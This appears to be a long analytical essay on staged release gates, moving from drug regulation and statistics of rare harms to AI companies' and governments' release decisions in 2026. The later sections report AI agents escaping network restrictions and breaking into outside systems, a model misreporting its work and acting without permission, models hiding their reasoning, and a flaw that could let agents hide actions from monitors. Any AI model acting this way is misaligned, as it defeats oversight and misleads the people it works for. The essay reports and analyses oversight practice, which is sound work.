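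A rival can also make stopping easier, as Waymo did in Cruise's case. Competition seems most likely to weaken a gate when a customer can choose the reviewer or when the first company to launch gains a lasting advantage. Customers have no such choice when there is a single public regulator, but governments may still worry about losing an industry to a country with looser rules.

### Harm that never happens

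The harm from a delay is usually easy to see. A company can say how much money it is losing, and its customers know what they are waiting for. But if a refusal prevents an accident, nobody can identify the people it saved. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found a similar imbalance in American elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although the study estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

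Frances Kelsey is a rare official who became famous for refusing to approve a drug. As a new FDA reviewer in 1960, Kelsey repeatedly declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe, because the company's safety evidence was too weak. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and it harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. Americans could see what the refusal had prevented because other countries had approved the drug. If every country had refused it, Kelsey would probably have been remembered, if at all, as a slow reviewer.

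### When regulators are too cautious

Drug regulators can also make the opposite error of holding back useful drugs, partly because that error is harder to see. Once a harmful drug is on the market, its victims can be identified, and so can the official who approved it. People who die waiting for a useful drug often don't know it exists. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said in a 1974 speech to the National Press Club that the agency couldn't find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count.

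In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell afterwards from about 40 a year to about 16, and argued that patients lost more from missing treatments than they gained from being spared useless ones. Critics replied that drug development had begun to slow before 1962 and had slowed in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain, which suggests that the stricter law explained part of the decline.

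The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. A conventional trial gives a useless drug about a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) weighs the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. It concludes that for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, accepting a chance roughly ten times as high would be better for patients. It does not recommend such a lax standard for milder diseases, and its calculation doesn't settle who should pay for the extra drugs that turn out not to work.

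Patients can push regulators towards approval by making the harm from delay visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and accelerated approval followed four years later. Patients who wanted the gene therapy Elevidys got shipments resumed within weeks. Regulators can therefore be too cautious about one drug and too lenient about another, depending on whether the people harmed by a refusal are organised.

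Deadlines are another way to make officials pay attention to delay, but they may cause hasty decisions. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has agreed to target dates for its reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data and said corrected figures did not support the finding, but the researchers maintained that they did.

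Decision-makers may also overreact to their own last mistake. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting with a failing project affected later decisions differently from abandoning a promising one. An agency that has just approved a dangerous product may likewise judge the next application differently from one that has just delayed a good drug, even if the evidence is the same.

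## What can an early stage reveal, and when is stopping worthwhile?

Even an unbiased reviewer under no outside pressure would depend on what the early stage had revealed, and early stages often reveal very little about rare harms.

### No harm in 10,000 uses

Suppose 10,000 people try a new product and none is harmed. The product may be harmless, or it may carry a small risk and the group was lucky. If each user has a chance p of being harmed, the chance that all n users escape harm is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this formula, known as the rule of three, the 95% upper limit for 10,000 users is 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300.

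Now suppose the product harms 1 user in 50,000. A trial of 10,000 people would have 0.2 cases on average, and the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 18%. If no case appeared and the company then sold the product to 50 million people, about 1,000 of them would be harmed. The trial would need about 150,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

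A clean trial should hardly reassure anyone about a harm this rare. A reviewer who initially thought the product was as likely as not to have this flaw should still put the chance at 45% afterwards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does a similar calculation for tests of AI models with 520 prompts. A clean result cuts the odds that a model causes harm once in 100 prompts, rather than once in 200, by a factor of about 14. It cuts the odds of harm once in 1,000 prompts, rather than once in 2,000, by only 23%.

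Surgeons have read too much into series of operations with no serious complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. These are worst cases, and a smaller series gives a higher figure even if the operation is no more dangerous. But Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature to call such an operation the method of choice on the basis of a single series.

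Drug trials are larger but have the same limits. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) examined 200 medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Companies had tested the median medicine for a common disease on 1,708 people. If none of them had suffered a particular side effect, its true rate could still have been about 1 in 570.

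The rule of three also works only if someone recognises a case. That is reasonable to expect for a strange new injury but not for a heart attack, which many patients would have had anyway. A 2007 analysis estimated that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, from a base of about 36 per 10,000 patients. In a group of 1,700 patients, that would mean about nine heart attacks instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial would have needed about 60,000 patients to detect it reliably. European regulators suspended the drug, but the FDA later concluded from a large trial that the extra risk wasn't there, and began lifting its restrictions in 2013.

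Small trials are much better at detecting common harms. According to *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*, 870 patients watched for a month are enough to distinguish a monthly rate of 1 in 10 from 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore sometimes measure something common that leads to the rarer harm. In Britain's crop trials, they counted weeds and their seeds rather than waiting for farmland birds to disappear.

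### Harms that a bigger trial would also miss

The arithmetic above assumes that each use has the same, independent chance of causing harm. Some harms don't fit that assumption, and adding users to an early stage won't reveal them.

Some harms appear only when a technology is in wide use. Sunlight turns the exhaust of many cars into smog, so a test fleet of a few hundred would never have produced any. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists smog among several harms that scientists identified only after the product responsible was in large-scale use. Another is the damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons, which people had thought benign. Driverless cars may have a milder version of this problem. A handful of them stalled by a power cut is a nuisance, but several hundred could block a city's buses.

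A harm that takes five years to develop won't appear in a one-year trial of any size. A small trial can also miss harms that develop within the year. International guidelines for long-term medicines ask companies to follow at least 100 patients for a year. If none of the 100 develops a given problem, its rate could still be about 3%, by the rule of three. For at least 58% of the long-term medicines that Duijnhoven and colleagues examined, companies had followed fewer than 1,000 people for a year.

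Deliberate attacks are different because the attacker chooses when and how to use the product. Suppose a company fits a new lock to 10,000 doors and has no break-ins for a year. The rule of three would put the risk for each door below 1 in 3,300 a year. But burglars have little reason to study a lock that hardly anyone owns. Once it is on a million doors, a burglar may find a trick that opens it and post a video, which would put every door with that lock at risk. The company could hire people to attack the lock before the launch, but they may try the wrong methods. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes the same weakness in deliberate searches for failures in AI models, which can also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

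### When it makes sense to finish a bad project

Finishing a project can be worthwhile even after bad news from an early stage. Suppose a project costs $100 million in total, and its owner has spent $80 million when the expected benefit falls to $60 million. The owner can't recover the $80 million, but spending the remaining $20 million to finish brings an expected $60 million, a net gain of $40 million over stopping. If the owner had known this at the start, the project should not have begun, because its total cost exceeds its benefit.

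If going ahead with the project would also cause $50 million of expected harm to other people, the owner still gains $40 million by finishing, but society as a whole loses $10 million. The table shows how the answer changes depending on when the bad news arrives.

| Already spent | Left to spend | Owner's gain from finishing | Society's gain from finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $100 million | −$40 million | −$90 million |
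| $40 million | $60 million | $0 | −$50 million |
| $80 million | $20 million | $40 million | −$10 million |
| $95 million | $5 million | $55 million | $5 million |

On these figures, an owner who has already spent $80 million profits by going on, because finishing costs $20 million and the expected benefit is $60 million. The decision may still look like a refusal to write off the money. It would be a bias if the expected benefit had fallen to $15 million and the owner still paid $20 million to finish because the earlier spending felt too large to waste. A new manager might correct that mistake, but would still finish the project if the expected benefit were $60 million.

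The harm to others creates a conflict of interest that better judgement inside the company won't remove either. If the law made the owner pay for the harm, the gain of $40 million would become a loss of $10 million and the owner would stop. A regulator that counted the harm would also decide to stop. Makena's manufacturer was in a roughly similar position, since it earned money from each sale while patients bore the risk of blood clots.

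In the last row of the table, even an impartial regulator should let the project finish, although it should have refused it in every earlier row. The old licensing procedure for American reactors placed its final gate at about this stage. But if a regulator always reasons this way, companies have a motive to spend quickly and present it with a nearly finished project. American companies that merged quietly before 1976 used the same tactic. A regulator may have to refuse some nearly finished projects, even at a loss, to discourage other companies from trying this.

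The table assumes that a half-finished project is worth nothing. If the owner could sell it for $50 million, selling would be better than finishing. Such a sale is often impossible, as Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A steel plant is useful only for making steel, so if demand for steel has fallen, other steel companies won't pay much for it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

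The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem for whole technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One of his examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen how much they would pollute the air. By the time the harm was clear, many people's jobs and daily journeys depended on cars.

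Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues that experience since the 1970s shows the dilemma to be less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Regulators don't need years of experience with a new engine to know that its exhaust may be dangerous, because they know what the gases in it do. Where accidents are rare and hard to predict, as in aviation and nuclear power, engineers have built in several layers of protection without knowing exactly which accident they were preventing. Most of the successes in Parson's account are of these two kinds. The slow and bitter disputes were mainly about previously unknown kinds of harm, such as ozone depletion.

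This is a fair correction, but Parson adds a limit. Regulation of familiar pollutants usually lagged behind their spread and then caught up, an approach that works only if the damage builds gradually and is reversible.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) questions the idea of an outside authority that has to choose between acting early and acting late. Researchers and companies pursue particular purposes from the start, so others can examine and dispute those purposes long before anyone can measure the effects. The review panel for the SPICE balloon test did this when it asked about possible future uses. Examining purposes is less helpful for identifying unintended side effects.

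Collingridge thought the dilemma had remedies, which Genus and Stirling describe. They are mostly ways to limit the losses from mistakes. He thought a country should keep several technologies available so that it doesn't depend on one. It should prefer those with low fixed costs, small units and short construction times, because it can abandon them without losing much. Such choices may mean giving up the savings from building on a large scale. Liebert and Schmidt warn that if governments applied Collingridge's criteria strictly, new technologies might never be developed.

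Staged deployment is another way to try to escape the dilemma, since it produces some evidence while stopping is still easy. It works for harms that appear among the first few thousand users, but much less well for harms like smog that appear only with widespread use.

### The value of waiting

Economists have calculated the value of keeping a decision open. The standard book on the subject is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), and an earlier paper by Pindyck explains the idea with an invented widget factory.

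The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%. If the firm builds now, it can expect to make widgets worth $1,100 in today's money. The expected profit is $300, so building now looks like a good investment.

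But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth $1,650, for a profit of $850. There is a 50% chance of this, and the profit comes a year later, so the plan is worth 0.5 × $850 / 1.1, or $386 today. Waiting is worth $86 more than building now, even though building now is profitable. The usual rule that a firm should invest whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost is therefore wrong here, because building now gives up the chance to decide later.

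Waiting is worthwhile only if the investment is hard to undo and the firm is able to delay it. In Pindyck's example, a firm that could get back the $800 it spent on a factory would lose little by building at once. If a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one factory, a firm that waits may lose the whole market. Waiting also means giving up more profit if the factory is very profitable. In Pindyck's example, the firm should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642.

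The widget price changes whether or not the firm builds, so the firm can learn about it by waiting. But nobody learns a new drug's side effects until somebody takes it, so a regulator that only waits won't discover them. A small trial followed by a gate can provide that information at limited risk. The same reasoning applies to irreversible harm, such as a gene drive spreading through a wild species. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a good drug.

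### When a gate is worth the delay

A gate is worth having if

**chance that it changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of waiting.**

The widget factory fits this rule. Waiting changes the decision half the time, when the price falls. It then avoids a loss of $250 next year, or $227 in today's money, so the left side is about $114. Delaying construction by a year loses about $27 in profit. The difference is the same $86, apart from rounding.

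Suppose there is a 50% chance that the earlier product has the flaw that harms 1 user in 50,000, that a full release with the flaw would do $200 million more harm than good, and that each month of delay costs $5 million. A trial of 10,000 people has an 18% chance of revealing the flaw if it exists, so it has a 9% chance of changing the decision. A 9% chance of avoiding a $200 million loss makes the gate worth about $18 million, or about three and a half months of delay. A trial of 150,000 people would be worth about $95 million, or 19 months of delay, but it would also be likely to harm about three people if the product had the flaw.

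These figures assume that a single case would be enough to stop the release. If officials would dismiss one case as a coincidence, the gate is worth less. If they would go ahead whatever happened, it has no value as a gate, though the trial might still produce useful data. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle, which was repeatedly waived, was like this. A gate that would refuse everything also can't sort good products from bad, and a plain ban would be cheaper. A gate can also change the applicant's decision, as when a company drops a bad project because it expects a refusal.

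False alarms reduce a gate's value. If one harmless product in 20 has a coincidental case during the trial and officials stop it, the value of those lost products must be subtracted from the gate's benefit. A gate is also worth less the easier a product is to withdraw after release, because withdrawal would prevent some of the same losses. If regulators could find the flaw and withdraw the product within weeks, the loss from skipping the gate might be $20 million instead of $200 million, and the smaller trial would then justify only about 11 days of delay.

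For the rarest harms, the main difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a flaw is before the trial. Someone who puts that chance at 1% instead of 50%, and agrees with everything else in the original example, should accept a delay of about two days for the smaller trial. A clean result from that trial would do almost nothing to settle the disagreement over which estimate is right.

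## What have AI companies' own release gates done?

An AI company that decides whether to release its own model is judging a project it has already paid for, as the Pentagon did with Sentinel, and its rivals may launch first. AI developers nevertheless set up release gates voluntarily. Between 2019 and early December 2026, companies used them to delay several models by weeks or months and to limit who could use others. In the clearest refusal, OpenAI cancelled its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns, but a successor was on the market within two months.

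### GPT-2 in four sizes

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly fluent English. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

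OpenAI had set no threshold for stopping. It watched for misuse between releases and reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of any. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, so withholding OpenAI's version would have done little to limit access. The gate delayed the full release by almost nine months.

### Promises to pause

The next gates had written thresholds. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training until they were. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, with thresholds in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The two most important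 are High and Critical.

For more than two years, when a model crossed a threshold, its developer added safeguards and released it anyway. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections. About a week earlier, it had narrowed its security standard for such models, no longer requiring protection against theft by the most sophisticated insiders. OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards in 2025 as its models approached its High threshold for biology.

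In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy included a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic gave a fuller explanation in June, arguing that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in several countries, to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

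The copy of GPT-2 gives this argument some support, since holding back a model does little good if someone else publishes an equivalent. But a gate that can block a release only when no rival is close will rarely block one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that leading American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, raised another objection in TIME. Painter feared that without a fixed point that forces a halt, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that would set off an alarm. NASA's engineers had come to accept damage to the shuttle's seals in much the same way.

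### Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after loosening its policy, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but voluntarily limited access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

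Anthropic said that its scaling policy had not required this restriction. A company can therefore be more cautious than its written rules. But Anthropic could also have released the model without breaking its policy, so outsiders had no commitment to hold it to.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

A release gate is supposed to keep a dangerous model away from the public while the company tests it, but in July 2026 the testing itself caused harm. Without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was using in hacking tests got past its network restrictions and broke into some systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

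OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused some reinforcement learning, the training phase in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in this training for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

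Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. But eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the pause "narrower than the word implies", and OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests.

Pressure from staff may have contributed to the decision. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some training by early September, and that some people in the industry saw both companies' pauses as a direct result of the letter. But OpenAI, at least, had another reason to act, because it had just learned that its test environments could leak.

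### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

While OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face incident, it was also testing an unreleased model called Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them.
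- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had drawn that conclusion the night before from a few days of test results and expert opinions. It then paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring the rest for dangerous actions.

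Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Uncertainty was a reason for caution in this case, whereas on the eve of the Challenger launch it was held against the engineers who wanted to wait.

OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further safeguards, according to Fortune's August report. But work on Astra that met the new requirements continued. On August 18 a "significant number" of other research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28.

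OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The model had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because it might have come across those flaws in training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 newer ones. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

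In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra safe enough to release. It planned to make the model available soon, but to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first and later extend them to more people working on cyber defence. In the terms used for other technologies, the gate produced a delay followed by a restriction. Outsiders can't tell how long the delay was, because OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand.

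### Was the evidence for releasing Astra good enough?

OpenAI had to show that Astra's safeguards would protect against criminals using the model for attacks and against the model taking harmful actions nobody had asked for.

To test the first danger, OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking tasks. Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of requests that got past the model fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. An attacker who can try many times would still expect to get past the model fairly soon. OpenAI relies on other safeguards to catch such attempts, including automatic filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts.

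For the second danger, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Like a small drug trial, the test can't rule out a rare problem, which could still appear when a widely used model works on an enormous number of tasks.

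OpenAI also concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the public version of its system was better protected than the version its researchers used. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the research it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

The new monitoring covers much more. Automatic detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

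### A second pause in September

On September 20, less than three weeks after OpenAI declared Astra ready, another of its AI agents got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The agent was practising searches on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to have live internet access.

OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

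The first assumption was wrong and the second held up. According to a Chinese state television report, 吴 (2026), *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the training run after two and a half hours. This was well beyond the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alerts. But the agent's escape may not have counted as one, and staff may have contained it before they shut down the whole run. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the one in July.

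OpenAI resumed training and internal use of the models on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The wider pause therefore lasted at most 11 days. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published the results of a trial review from earlier in the year. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired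 every weakness affecting the safeguards it used, but they had not checked the repairs.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, a decision it confirmed on September 28 (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It had planned to launch the model in October (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

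OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

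The September 20 incident, eight days before the cancellation, appears to have involved a different model. OpenAI described the agent in that incident as running on a research model, and Jain's reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra concerned that model's test results.

OpenAI gave up less than a drug company does when it abandons a medicine after a failed trial. It was already working on models that it expected to be more capable, and by November 17 the research group Epoch AI was comparing the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with a rival's latest model. If GPT-6.2 is seen as a repaired GPT-6.1, the refusal was a delay of several weeks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. The decision is good evidence that a company will drop a version that fails its tests when the next one is close. It is much weaker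 evidence of what the company would do if the next version had the same faults.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei, its chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation and describes steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Three of those steps were delays, each at a different stage.

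| What Anthropic held back | Reason | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The start of training for its next model | To protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| The general release of new frontier models | The filters that detect misuse were not good enough | Until the filters improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | While that work continued |

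News reports often mixed these up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on all three but says the six-week delay applies to the release of an existing model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the training delay correctly, but the headline is about a release. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, begins with the pause on releases, while Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, begins with the training delay.

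The six weeks apply to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A model can't be misused or escape before this phase begins, so a gate there acts earlier than any of OpenAI's. The pause on releases applies to models Anthropic had already built and perhaps could have sold.

Amodei said that Anthropic's training delay, unlike OpenAI's, was not prompted by a security incident. According to Nolan, the company may extend the delay if its safety and security work hasn't progressed enough by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes another new gate, a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei thinks the wait should eventually be perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model.

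### Models that stay inside the company

The limits on internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company before or without a public release, may turn out to matter most. Employees can give such a model access to code, computers and research that ordinary customers never see.

A week before Amodei's essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources said that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some models hid or misrepresented their reasoning.

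Refusing to release these models would protect the public from misuse by customers. It wouldn't prevent another Hugging Face incident, because the models in that case were already inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one, so withholding its best model may not slow development.

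Mills's sources were anonymous, and people worried about a model have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. But their worries fit what happened in 2026, when models under test or in training caused both incidents that led OpenAI to pause.

### Companies as judges of their own thresholds

Critics mainly object that the same company writes the threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and can change it afterwards. OpenAI decided both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced plans to revise the framework it was applying, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic removed its promise to pause before ever having to keep it in full. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases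 a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Some of these changes made the rules stricter. OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, when no model was close to the Critical level, and the company wanted a version that covered training as well as release. After an incident during testing, keeping the old rules would have been worse than changing them. But outsiders have to trust OpenAI to judge whether a change is necessary or just convenient. Some employees don't trust it to do so, and several told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

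Published thresholds also played a small part in the actual stops:

| Stop | What prompted it | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 2019 | General worry about misuse | Full release after almost nine months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability, though the policy didn't require a stop | Access for selected organisations |
| OpenAI's training, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face incident | Restarted after two weeks, the largest run on August 28 |
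| Astra, August 2026 | A published threshold | Cleared on September 1 with restricted cyber access |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | An agent reaching the internet | Restarted on October 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | Cancelled, with a successor out by mid-November |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A higher standard the company had just adopted | Training due to start in January |

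Only Astra's delay clearly began with a threshold the company had already published. The other stops depended on an incident or on managers' judgment at the time. This is partly to the companies' credit, because they were often stricter than their rules required. It also means someone reading those rules in 2025 couldn't have predicted most of the stops.

The companies reply that their delays set them back substantially, which a gate that was only for show wouldn't do. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead, and calls a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. For a company three months ahead, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

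Outsiders can't easily check how much the training delay hurts Anthropic. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one person asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would use its computers for later phases of training in the meantime. Another answered that moving so many researchers would itself hurt the company, and a third thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much harm, although they may have been reacting to other parts of the essay.

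The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't. His larger objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) is that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate" for the systems it is trying to build. An expensive delay doesn't resolve that objection, because a company can spend heavily on safeguards that still aren't good enough.

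Outside evaluators who can look inside a company make it harder to hide bad evidence, but the company still decides whether to stop. Independent auditors made the pollution readings in Gujarat more accurate, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI that could have defeated its monitoring. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access", according to Johnson.

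## What have governments done at AI release gates?

In June 2026 the US government overruled an AI company's decision to release a model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department lifted the order after 18 days. That same month, officials persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from most of its customers for about two weeks.

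### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have had something close to Mythos.

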